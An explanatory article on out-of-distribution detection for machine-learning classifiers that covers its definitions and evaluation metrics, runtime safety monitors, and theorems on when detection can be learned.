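# Out-of-distribution detection: when can an AI system tell that it is in an unfamiliar situation?

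## What it means to recognise an unfamiliar input

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of telling, from an input or a batch of inputs, whether a machine-learning system is working outside the conditions its training data covered. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Suppose engineers train a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs, and a user gives it a photograph of an airplane. The classifier can only answer "cat" or "dog", and both are wrong. It also attaches a probability to its answer. That probability can be high because, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, an airplane may happen to have the features that separate cats from dogs, although it looks like neither.

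A new cat photograph from the same source as the training pictures is a familiar, or in-distribution, input, while an airplane photograph is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, because it comes from a different source. A source here is a probability distribution, an imagined process that produces inputs x together with their correct labels y. The training data are a finite sample from one such process.

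Inputs can become unfamiliar in two main ways. In semantic shift, new classes or meanings appear. The airplane is an example, and the classifier has no way to label it correctly. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, a fox shown to a cat-and-dog classifier. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the correct labelling rule stays the same, so p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. The same paper's example is a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, which a classifier can still label correctly. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a delivery drone that has to fly at night with a vision model trained on daytime pictures.

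Researchers also grade unfamiliar inputs by distance. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble familiar ones, as a wolf resembles a dog (*Vision Also You Need*, 2026), and far-OOD inputs are plainly different. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, applies the distinction to CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Pictures of other objects count as near, and digits, textures and scenery count as far. Distance is less obvious for ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, so Zhang, Yang and colleagues sorted its test sets by how well existing detectors did on them, and "near" there means little more than hard for the detectors of 2023.

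None of this sets a boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and Sinha and colleagues noted that the field had no agreed, precise definition of OOD data. Zhang and colleagues proposed that a distribution is out-of-distribution, roughly, if some region of inputs and labels contains nearly all of its probability and almost none of the familiar distribution's. Pictures of cars meet that condition for a dataset of animals. Taken literally, the definition also covers night-time pictures of dogs if the training source could only produce daytime ones. Yet their benchmark counts covariate-shifted pictures, such as a blurry picture of a dog, as familiar because the correct label hasn't changed.

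Under covariate shift, it is hard to say when an input becomes unfamiliar. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 test pictures in steps, and a standard network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. These figures don't show at which step the pictures stopped being familiar. The boundary is clearer with new classes, since a picture either belongs to one of the classifier's classes or does not. This may be one reason why most benchmarks rely on new classes.

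Anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition are older fields that study closely related problems. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces the interest back to a 1969 definition of an outlier as an observation that deviates markedly from the rest of its sample. An outlier in this sense may be a rare example from the same source as the training data, such as a hairless cat, so it does not necessarily show that the input came from a new source. The definition also leaves users to decide how to measure deviation and how much deviation counts as marked.

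### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

An OOD detector typically gives each input a score for how familiar it looks and flags the input if the score falls below a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, introduced the simplest score in wide use, which is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class. Suppose a classifier whose only classes are "dog" and "cat" is given a picture of an airplane. If it assigns 0.55 to "dog" and 0.45 to "cat", the score is 0.55, and a detector with a threshold of 0.7 flags the picture. If it assigns 0.97 to "dog", the detector doesn't flag it.

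A false alarm is a familiar input that the detector flags, and a miss is an unfamiliar input that it accepts. Raising the threshold for accepting an input reduces misses but increases false alarms, so a pair of error rates describes a detector at only one setting. *In or Out?* (2023) defines the two summary figures that researchers usually report. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random familiar input scores as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. FPR@95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

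Ten invented confidence scores are enough to compute both:

| Familiar image | Score | Unfamiliar image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.99 | Wolf | 0.92 |
| Dog | 0.95 | Fox | 0.70 |
| Second dog | 0.90 | Airplane | 0.60 |
| Second cat | 0.80 | Truck | 0.55 |
| Half-hidden cat | 0.65 | Teapot | 0.52 |

AUROC is the percentage of pairs, each made of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, in which the familiar image scores higher. There are 25 such pairs here. Two familiar images score higher than the wolf, four score higher than the fox, and all five score higher than each of the airplane, the truck and the teapot. The familiar image therefore scores higher in 2 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 21 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 84%.

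For FPR@95, the threshold must be low enough to accept at least 95% of the familiar images. With only five, that means accepting all of them, so the threshold is 0.65. The wolf and the fox both score above 0.65, so the detector accepts two of the five unfamiliar images and FPR@95 is 40%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale, which they call debatable, that rates an AUROC between 80% and 90% as good. This detector's AUROC is 84%, yet it misses two-fifths of the unfamiliar images at this threshold. The threshold is this low only because of the half-hidden cat. Without that image, the threshold rises to 0.80 and the detector accepts only the wolf, so FPR@95 halves to 20%, while AUROC rises to 90%.

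Papers differ on which inputs count as "positive" in these names. Many count familiar inputs as the positives, so a "false positive" is an unfamiliar input that the detector missed. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) followed this convention, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does. But *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats unfamiliar inputs as the positives, as do Zhang and colleagues. Their false positive rate is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. To catch all five unfamiliar images in the table, the threshold has to rise above the wolf's 0.92, and the detector then flags three of the five familiar images, a false positive rate of 60%. The same ten scores give 40% under the first convention, while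 AUROC is 84% under both. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) mixes up the two conventions when it defines FPR@95 as the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar and then describes it as a tendency to false alarms.

### New source, wrong answer, harmful action

Discussions of OOD detection often conflate three questions about an input: whether it comes from a new source, whether the model will be wrong on it, and whether acting on the model's output would do harm. Most benchmarks score detectors on whether they can identify inputs from a new source, but the people who want detectors usually care about whether the model will be wrong. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that researchers say they want to catch failures, but then test their methods against outlier labels that don't reflect whether the classifier made a mistake.

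Whether a detector should flag the dog in the raincoat depends on what it is meant to detect. Suppose the classifier calls the dog a cat and the detector flags the picture. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) explains that detection of new classes treats every covariate-shifted picture as familiar, so this flag counts as a false alarm. In failure detection, the same flag counts as a success because it stopped a wrong answer.

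Guérin and colleagues measured how much detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting a model's errors. They used the true labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every unfamiliar input and accepts every familiar one, and measured the share of a model's errors it caught across 27 unfamiliar test sets and two network designs. When the unfamiliar inputs were new classes, the median share was below 93%, because the detector accepts familiar images that the model misclassifies. When they were blurred, brightened or deliberately doctored images, the detector caught a smaller share and also rejected many images that the model had classified correctly. These figures depend on the mix of inputs. Each test added a whole set of unfamiliar images to the familiar ones. If unfamiliar inputs were rarer, mistakes on familiar inputs would make up more of the total, and the detector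 would catch a smaller share.

A monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs can also reject many that the model handles correctly. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find the runway in images of a landing approach, and it made an error on about 20% of 2,212 test images. One monitor compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and quantity of edges with the training range. It rejected 19% of the images, but the model had been wrong on only about a fifth of those, so the monitor did hardly better than rejecting images at random. Another monitor compared the model's internal activations with those that had accompanied correct detections. It rejected 11% of the images, and the model had been wrong on nearly two in five of those.

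Heavy random noise reversed the ranking. The model then failed on 82% of images, and the activation monitor caught about one error in seventeen. The appearance monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. Dario and colleagues chose a deliberately simple appearance monitor to illustrate the idea, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the best available methods perform. They do show that a monitor can be good at detecting inputs from an unfamiliar source and still be of little use to a pilot.

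Harm depends on more than the model. Sinha and colleagues argue that a learned model is one component of a robot and that the whole system should be judged, since a drone that fails to detect a pedestrian could cause a disaster unless another safeguard steps in. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed three measures for this purpose: the safety a monitor adds, the hazard that remains, and the useful operation lost by using it. The runway experiment used a simplified version that treats every image the model gets wrong as equally dangerous, so it still measured error, even though it described the results in terms of harm.

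### Who can raise the alarm

The warning may come from the model itself, through low confidence or an explicit refusal to answer. It may also come from a separate detector that examines the input, the model's output or its internal state. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, distinguishes these three targets. The paper proposes checking whether the internal state contains the features on which the model's answer normally relies, since a picture can look valid and produce a confident answer while those features are absent. Dario and colleagues argue that when the internal state looks odd, an observer can't tell whether the data are unfamiliar or the model has misread familiar data.

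Developers can detect some changes only by looking at many inputs together. Sinha and colleagues mention a pedestrian detector that is moved to a country with more pedestrians. Every picture there might look ordinary, and only how often pedestrians appear would have changed, so an out-of-distribution detector that scores one picture at a time would miss the change. Sinha and colleagues also separate three timescales: the split-second decision, the whole task or journey, and the months over which engineers collect data and retrain. A warning that comes too late to stop a drone's mistake can still help engineers decide what to add to the next training set.

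### How it became a safety question

The topic became part of AI safety with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed robustness to distributional change among five research problems about accidents. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings fail on noisy ones while remaining highly confident. They worried that such failures would go unnoticed. A wrong medical diagnosis given with high confidence may never be checked by a human, and a safety check that itself relies on a learned model can fail without any sign. They wanted a system in new conditions to perform well often and to signal when it performs badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Detection doesn't settle what the system should do next, they added, since in an emergency there may be no time to ask. They also described a more serious danger in exploration,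 where a system tries out actions in order to learn: a badly chosen action can destroy an agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave. If nobody can correct a failure afterwards, the warning has to come before the action, and some arguments about AI catastrophe depend on this condition. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) later made monitoring, the identification of hazards, one of its four main problems, and *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches specific causes of shift with the safety problems they relate to.

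### The rival views

Researchers disagree about how far detection can succeed. The most pessimistic view, based on theorems about learnability, is that no method can guarantee it without assumptions about what the unfamiliar inputs will be like. Other theorists reply that assumptions which hold in realistic settings are enough. Many practitioners rely on a trained classifier's confidence and internal features, where they expect unfamiliar inputs to differ from familiar ones. Another approach is to model the density of the training data and flag inputs that the model rates as improbable. Advocates of large-scale pretraining expect networks trained on large and varied data to have features fine enough to separate even a wolf from a dog. Li and colleagues object that these methods measure the wrong thing, such as the model's uncertainty about which familiar label to choose. Some researchers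 would rather build systems that decline to act or ask for help whenever a mistake seems likely, whether or not the input is unfamiliar.

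## The case that detection cannot be guaranteed without assumptions about the unknown

A developer can measure how often a detector flags familiar inputs by holding some of them back from training. Measuring how often it accepts unfamiliar inputs is harder, because the developer must first decide what those inputs will look like. Fang, Li and colleagues proved theorems about this difficulty in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work in every scenario, though they also describe scenarios in which a guarantee is possible.

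### What "learnable" means here

The theorems belong to PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of when a finite sample is enough to learn a good rule. The learning algorithm receives n labelled examples from the familiar distribution. It must output a rule h that either assigns an input to one of K familiar classes or rejects it as unfamiliar with an extra label, K + 1. When the rule is used, a share α of the inputs comes from an unfamiliar distribution. The algorithm is given neither α nor the unfamiliar distribution.

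The risk of a rule is its average loss. If every mistake costs 1, risk is simply the error rate. Write R_in(h) for the risk on familiar inputs and R_out(h) for the risk on unfamiliar ones. The risk on the mixture is then

R_α(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h).

A detection problem consists of a set of domains that might arise and a hypothesis space, which is the set of rules the algorithm may output. Each domain pairs one familiar distribution with one unfamiliar distribution. For a given domain and share of unfamiliar inputs, the excess risk is the algorithm's expected risk minus the lowest risk that any rule in the hypothesis space achieves. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if some algorithm's excess risk shrinks to zero as the number of training examples, n, grows, at the same rate for every domain in the set and every share. When the share is always zero, this becomes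 the usual definition of learnability for supervised learning.

The algorithm therefore only has to match the best available rule, which may itself be poor.

### When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap

Suppose each input is a single number. Familiar inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and unfamiliar ones from 0.5 to 1.5. Anything below 0.5 must be familiar, and anything above 1 must be unfamiliar. Half of each kind falls between 0.5 and 1, where the two kinds can't be distinguished, so a detector has to either accept or reject that region.

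If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, accepting everything in the overlap wrongly accepts half of the unfamiliar inputs, for an error rate of 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. Rejecting everything in the overlap wrongly flags half of the familiar inputs, for an error rate of 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45. If 90% of inputs are unfamiliar, the two error rates swap.

| Share of unfamiliar inputs | Error if the detector accepts the overlap | Error if it rejects the overlap |
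|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The training sample is a set of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 whether 10% or 90% of inputs are unfamiliar, so the algorithm cannot adapt to that share. A detector that accepts a fraction *a* of the overlap has an excess risk of 0.4 × (1 − *a*) in the first case and 0.4 × *a* in the second. These add up to 0.4, so at least one of them is 0.2 or more. Neither more training data nor deciding at random for each input would lower that figure.

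Fang and colleagues generalise this into a requirement that they call the linear condition. For every permitted domain and every share α,

lowest R_α = (1 − α) · (lowest R_in) + α · (lowest R_out),

where each "lowest" is taken separately over the whole hypothesis space.

The condition is necessary because the algorithm's output rule depends on the training sample, which does not depend on α. For each sample size, the algorithm's expected risk is therefore (1 − α) times one fixed number plus α times another, which is a straight line in α. If the excess risk shrinks to zero at every α as the sample grows, these lines converge on the curve of lowest achievable risk, so that curve must also be a straight line.

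In the example, that curve is not straight. The lowest risk is 0 when all inputs are familiar, because accepting everything is perfect, and 0 when all are unfamiliar, because rejecting everything is perfect. In between, it is the smaller of α/2 and (1 − α)/2, which peaks at 0.25 for an equal mix. The linear condition would require it to be 0 throughout.

Fang and colleagues made the same plot for an existing detector that uses an energy score computed from a classifier's outputs. They estimated its risk with samples of 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 examples, and each estimate was a straight line in α. When a gap separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs, the lowest achievable risk was also a straight line, so the detector's risk could approach it. When the inputs overlapped, the line for the lowest risk bent, so the detector's straight line could not match it across all values of α.

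The linear condition rules out a trade-off between performance on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It holds exactly when, for any tolerance, a single rule comes within that tolerance of the best possible performance on each. If only one domain is possible and only the share of unfamiliar inputs is unknown, the condition is sufficient as well as necessary. The proof is almost trivial, since the algorithm can ignore its training data and output a good rule that its designer chose in advance. This approach can fail when one algorithm has to serve many domains.

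If every domain is permitted, detection is not learnable for any hypothesis space in which at least two rules disagree about what to reject. To prove this, Fang and colleagues take an input that one rule accepts and another rejects, and let both the familiar and the unfamiliar distribution produce only that input. The first rule is then perfect on familiar inputs and the second on unfamiliar ones, but no rule is perfect on both. This example is contrived, since nobody would use a detector to separate two identical distributions. But partial overlap also violates the linear condition if some rules come arbitrarily close to zero risk on familiar inputs and others do so on unfamiliar ones.

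Familiar and unfamiliar inputs plausibly overlap in near-OOD cases, such as a distant, blurry animal that could be a dog or a wolf. Fang and colleagues suggest that some near-OOD tasks involve overlap, and leave open when near-OOD detection is feasible. They prove that any overlap makes detection unlearnable for neural networks trained on a single familiar class, and conjecture that there are some exceptions when there are several familiar classes. If the familiar classes overlap one another, no rule has zero risk on familiar inputs, and the argument from the linear condition no longer applies.

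A detection problem can be unlearnable even when the unavoidable excess risk is small. If the overlap in the example held 1% of each distribution instead of 50%, that risk across the 10% and 90% cases would fall from 0.2 to 0.004. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, explain that overlap makes the algorithm fail because the share of unfamiliar inputs is unknown, and that some overlapping domains become learnable once it is known. Even then, the detector can be poor. An engineer who knew that the share was 10% would accept every input in the overlap as familiar and match the lowest possible risk of 0.05, but the detector would miss half of all unfamiliar inputs.

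Garov and Chaudhuri add that the engineer could estimate the share of unfamiliar inputs from a batch of unlabelled inputs collected in use. In the example, only unfamiliar inputs exceed 1, and half of them do. Among 1,000 inputs, about 50 would lie above 1 if the share were 10%, and about 450 if it were 90%, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart. But to convert that count into a share, the engineer has to make an assumption about the unknown, namely that half of the unfamiliar inputs lie above 1.

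### Whether a different measure avoids the problem

Developers seldom choose a detector by its total error rate. They usually fix the false-alarm rate and then measure the fraction of unfamiliar inputs the detector misses, as FPR@95 does. This measure doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. In the example, a detector that rejects every input above 1 and also rejects 5% of familiar inputs, all from the overlap, accepts 45% of unfamiliar inputs, however common they are. AUROC doesn't depend on how common they are either, because it compares one random familiar input with one random unfamiliar input.

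The 2024 paper therefore examines whether detection becomes learnable when AUROC replaces risk. Detection is still not learnable over all domains, because the algorithm has no information about where the unfamiliar inputs lie. Suppose the familiar inputs still lie between 0 and 1, and the unfamiliar ones are spread either from 0.5 to 1.5 or from −0.5 to 0.5. In the first case, the best score ranks numbers between 0 and 0.5 as most familiar, those between 0.5 and 1 next, and everything outside the familiar range last, which gives an AUROC of 87.5%. In the second case, the best score swaps the order of the two halves of the familiar range and also reaches 87.5%.

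The training sample contains no information about which side to expect. A score designed for the right side gets 87.5% if that assumption is correct and 62.5% if it is wrong, while a score that treats both halves alike gets 75% either way. No score can beat 75% in both cases, so every score falls at least 12.5 points short of the best in one of them.

Fang and colleagues use similar reasoning to derive a linear condition for AUROC. If two possible unfamiliar distributions are blended in any proportion, the best AUROC against the blend must equal the weighted average of the best AUROCs against each distribution alone. The example violates this condition, because the average is 87.5% but the best AUROC against an equal blend is only 75%. The condition is necessary, but Fang and colleagues could not show that it is sufficient, even in settings where the condition for risk is sufficient, so their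 results for AUROC are less complete than those for risk.

### When the two kinds of input never overlap

Many tasks seem to involve no overlap, since no photograph of an airplane is also a photograph of a cat. Fang and colleagues therefore study the set of all domains with disjoint supports, meaning that the familiar and unfamiliar distributions never produce inputs in the same region. Each of these domains has a perfect detector, which accepts inputs in the familiar support and rejects everything else. The remaining question is whether an algorithm can learn a good enough approximation of that detector from familiar examples.

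In ordinary supervised learning, a set of accept-or-reject rules can be learned from examples if its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of acceptances and rejections. For example, rules that accept one interval of numbers and reject the rest have a VC dimension of 2. They can produce all four patterns on two numbers, but given any three numbers, no interval accepts the smallest and largest while rejecting the middle one. When the dimension is finite, a large enough sample gives a close estimate of every rule's error rate at once, so the rule that does best on the sample is close to the best overall.

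We can use an OOD detector's training sample to estimate only R_in, the risk on in-distribution inputs. A rule that accepts every input raises no false alarms on this sample, but neither does a rule that accepts only inputs within the support of the familiar distribution, so the sample gives no basis for choosing between them.

A finite VC dimension creates a further problem because it limits which boundaries the rules can draw. Suppose familiar inputs are 1 or 3 with equal probability, every unfamiliar input is 2, and the algorithm must choose an interval and accept the inputs inside it as familiar. The two kinds of input never overlap, but no interval classifies both perfectly. An interval that covers all three numbers makes no errors on familiar inputs, and one that covers only 1 makes no errors on unfamiliar inputs. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, the best choice is to accept all three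 numbers, with an error rate of 0.10. If 90% are unfamiliar, the best choice is to accept only 1 (or only 3), with an error rate of 0.05. As with overlapping distributions, the right choice depends on the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, which the algorithm isn't given.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable over all domains with disjoint supports whenever the set of available rules has finite VC dimension, every possible input is rejected by at least one rule, and there is no limit to how many inputs a rule can accept. The proof starts with a group of inputs that is larger than the VC dimension and that a single rule accepts in full. Because of the group's size, the rules cannot produce every division of it into familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The permitted domains include every such division, so they include at least one that no rule can produce.

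This argument depends on the algorithm having a limited set of rules to choose from, but allowing more rules does not remove the problem. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that disjoint supports are not enough to guarantee successful detection, even if the algorithm may output any rule and the sample size may vary with the domain. They also refuted a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would suffice as long as some available rule makes no errors.

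The corresponding theorem for AUROC is proved by a counting argument. A set of m inputs can be divided into a familiar and an unfamiliar group in 2^m − 2 ways. Let d be the VC dimension of the comparisons that the available scores can make between pairs of inputs. These scores can perfectly separate at most (e/d)^d × m^(2d+1) of the divisions, which grows far more slowly than 2^m. When m is large enough, there is at least one division that no available score separates perfectly. Detection is then not learnable under AUROC, provided that for each input some available score ranks it below all the others. Fang and colleagues show that (28d + 14) × log(14d + 7) possible inputs are enough for this result, which is about 1,470 when d is 10.

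### What it takes to get a guarantee

Each of the positive results narrows the set of permitted domains or adds a condition on the rules. The main ones for risk appear in both versions of the work, under different numbers:

| Permitted domains | Condition for learnability | Theorem in 2022 | Theorem in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports, finitely many possible inputs, one familiar class | Nearly every rule is available | 6 | 8 |
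| Disjoint supports, fully connected networks of sufficient size | Finitely many possible inputs | 10 | 14 |
| Finitely many familiar distributions | Compatibility | 8 | 11 |
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs together fill the input space fairly evenly | A rule without errors exists, and the hypothesis space has limited capacity | 9 | 12 |

When there are finitely many possible inputs and a single familiar class, detection is learnable over all domains in which no input is both familiar and unfamiliar if and only if the hypothesis space contains every possible accept-or-reject rule, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. This equivalence assumes that the space contains a rule that accepts everything and, for each input, a rule that rejects it. The algorithm in the proof accepts only inputs that appeared in the training data. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because none can match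 a training example. It wrongly rejects any familiar input missing from the training data, but such inputs become rarer as the sample grows. The result extends to several familiar classes if a separate classifier labels whatever the detector accepts, and if the loss for confusing two familiar classes is no greater than the loss for rejecting a familiar input.

A lemma in the 2024 paper shows how much data this takes. If there are r possible inputs, the expected probability of drawing a familiar input that is missing from a sample of n is at most r/(en), where e is about 2.718. A sample about 7.4 times as large as r therefore guarantees an expected false-alarm rate of at most 5%, which means about 7,400 examples for a sensor with 1,000 possible readings.

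Digital images also form a finite set. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are 256^3072 such pictures, or roughly 10^7398. The same bound would require about 10^7399 training pictures. With any realistic training set, the algorithm in the proof would flag almost every new photograph of a cat, because it accepts only exact copies of pictures it has stored.

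Even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap (disjoint supports), no algorithm can guarantee detection at realistic sample sizes. Suppose a random half of all possible pictures were familiar and the rest unfamiliar. A million training examples would reveal almost nothing about any picture outside the sample, and every detector would be wrong about half the time on an equal mix of familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Real photographs are nothing like a random half of all pixel patterns, but a detector that exploits this relies on a stronger assumption than disjoint supports.

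In a fully connected neural network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Fang and colleagues prove that some architecture of this kind makes detection learnable over all domains with disjoint supports if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Any larger architecture, in a sense they define, then works too. A large enough network can reproduce every rule on a finite set of inputs, but when the set is infinite, a network of fixed size fails because its VC dimension is finite.

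Every digital system meets the finiteness condition, but the theorem is of little practical use for image classifiers because the network it requires is too large to build. To reproduce every accept-or-reject rule on 10^7398 pictures, the network would need about 10^7398 bits to store its weights.

The same theorem covers detectors that apply a threshold to a network's highest class probability or its energy score, and Fang and colleagues offer it as theoretical support for those methods. This support is limited because learnability only requires that some algorithm can find suitable weights, and the theorem gives no reason to think that ordinary training on class labels will find them.

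**Finitely many familiar distributions.** A designer may know that the familiar data come from one of a finite list of distributions. Fang and colleagues motivate this case by noting that researchers build their models on a handful of datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If the input space is bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each familiar distribution on the list and any tolerance, a single rule must come within that tolerance of the best possible performance on familiar inputs, and also of the best possible performance on each unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them.

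Suppose familiar inputs are spread over the interval from 0 to 1. If all the possible unfamiliar distributions lie outside that interval, the rule "accept numbers from 0 to 1" perfectly separates familiar inputs from each of them, and the condition holds. The condition fails if the possibilities also include a distribution from 0.5 to 1.5.

The algorithm in the proof stores a reference sample and a suitable rule for every familiar distribution on the list. It compares the training data with the reference samples, infers which distribution the data came from, and outputs the stored rule. The excess risk shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. The training data are used only to choose an entry from the list, and all the information about unfamiliar inputs comes from the stored rules. A dataset such as CIFAR-10 is a sample, not a distribution, so working with a few datasets doesn't by itself show a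 designer which rules to store.

The remaining result covers what Fang and colleagues call density-based spaces. They fix a background measure over the possible inputs, such as the uniform distribution on an interval. Relative to that measure, an equal mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs must have a density between 1/b and b for some constant b. This rules out empty regions and highly concentrated clusters. Detection is learnable if every permitted domain also has a rule that makes no errors and the hypothesis space has a finite Natarajan dimension, a version of the VC dimension for several classes.

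The algorithm in this proof generates artificial points at random according to the background measure. Among the rules that fit the familiar training data without error, it selects the one that rejects the most artificial points. Suppose the possible inputs run from 0 to 2, with familiar ones spread over the lower half and unfamiliar ones over the upper half, and each rule accepts the inputs in one interval. Given 99 familiar examples, the algorithm would choose roughly the narrowest interval that contains them all. That interval leaves out about 2% of familiar inputs on average.

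The lower limit on the density means that any region without familiar inputs contains unfamiliar ones, so rejecting as much as possible is the right policy. The upper limit prevents unfamiliar inputs from crowding into a thin strip just inside the learned boundary, where a rule that is wrong about very few background points could still miss nearly all the unfamiliar inputs.

Finite capacity was an obstacle for disjoint supports in general, but it is useful here because the error-free rule excludes cases such as the number 2 lying between 1 and 3. The density condition is demanding for photographs, however. If the background is uniform over pixel values, unfamiliar inputs would have to include every kind of visual static. If the background is a collection of realistic pictures, someone has to decide which pictures belong in it. That decision resembles outlier exposure, in which developers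 choose unfamiliar examples and train a model to be unsure about them.

### A universal detector and a useful one

The impossibility theorems concern algorithms that must succeed on every domain in a very large set, as if an adversary who knew the algorithm could choose the worst domain for it. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that benchmarks contain no such adversary, and they suggest that average-case theory might give more favourable results. A hospital that wants its X-ray classifier to flag photographs of hands needs a detector for only one domain or a few. No theorem here rules that out, and for a single domain where the X-rays and the photographs have disjoint supports, a suitable rule exists even if the share of photographs is unknown.

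High benchmark scores therefore don't contradict the theorems. A benchmark fixes the unfamiliar distributions in advance, so a detector that separates CIFAR-10 from pictures of digits has succeeded on the domain the researchers selected. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should design different algorithms for different scenarios.

Following that advice requires knowing which scenario applies, and familiar training data cannot show which one does. Numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 look the same whether the unfamiliar inputs will later come from the right, from the left or from the middle of the familiar range. A developer who claims a guarantee has to justify the assumptions behind it with other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system will be used or inputs collected after deployment.

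## The case that realistic assumptions make detection learnable

OOD detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks, although most theorems about them are negative. Garov and Chaudhuri try to explain this mismatch by asking which assumptions are enough for a guarantee, and by weakening the guarantee itself. They focus on domains where a perfect detector exists. In these domains, not knowing the share of unfamiliar inputs isn't a problem, because a detector that rarely errs on either kind of input has a low error rate on any mix of the two.

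### A sample size that depends on the domain

Fang and colleagues required uniform learnability, in which one sample size is enough for every permitted domain. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider non-uniform learnability, in which the number of familiar examples needed may depend on the domain. The algorithm draws examples until its stopping rule is met, which must eventually happen. The resulting detector must reach the accuracy the developer chose, except with a small probability that the developer also chose.

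Suppose familiar inputs form equally common clusters that lie far apart. With ten clusters, a few dozen examples will probably include at least one from each, but with a million clusters, the algorithm needs millions of examples. No single sample size is enough for every number of clusters, but the algorithm can determine when to stop by drawing fresh familiar inputs and counting how many fall outside the clusters already sampled.

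That check measures only false alarms, so the algorithm has to rule out misses in some other way. The procedure Garov and Chaudhuri propose considers every permitted domain that could have produced the training examples. It accepts an input only if no unfamiliar distribution in those domains could produce it. As long as the true domain is among the permitted ones, the procedure never accepts an unfamiliar input. Whether it accepts most familiar inputs depends on the assumptions.

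### Disjoint supports are not enough

If the developer assumes only that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, the procedure accepts only exact copies of training examples, since any other input might be unfamiliar. Other algorithms can't do much better in the worst case. In Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample, familiar inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, except that some domains have a tiny hole at an unknown place. Each of those domains has a single unfamiliar input, a number inside the hole. Another domain has no hole, and its single unfamiliar input lies outside the interval.

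If the interval of familiar numbers has a small enough hole, the training examples won't reveal it. An algorithm that accepts almost the whole interval will usually accept the unfamiliar number in the hole, while one that rejects much of the interval will raise many false alarms when there is no hole. If a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α). When 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this limit is 9%, only one percentage point below the error rate of a detector that accepts every input.

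A perfect detector for any of these domains only has to reject one number. The set of rules that reject exactly one number has a VC dimension of 1, so the example refutes Fang and colleagues' conjecture that a finite VC dimension would be enough.

### A known gap

Suppose instead that the developer knows a distance τ such that every unfamiliar input lies more than τ away from every possible familiar one. A ball of radius τ around a training example then contains no unfamiliar inputs. A detector that accepts only the inputs inside these balls never misses an unfamiliar input. Its false alarms are the familiar inputs that lie outside all the balls.

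For example, familiar inputs might be uniform between 0 and 1, with a known gap of 0.1. If the interval is divided into ten cells of width 0.1, one training example anywhere in a cell covers the whole cell. A given cell receives none of n examples with probability 0.9^n, so the expected uncovered share is at most 0.9^n, which falls below 1% at n = 44. Fewer examples are actually enough, because a ball also covers parts of neighbouring cells, and an exact calculation gives 24. If the familiar inputs could have any distribution on the interval, 368 examples would always be enough, by the lemma of Fang and colleagues about unseen inputs, applied to the ten cells.

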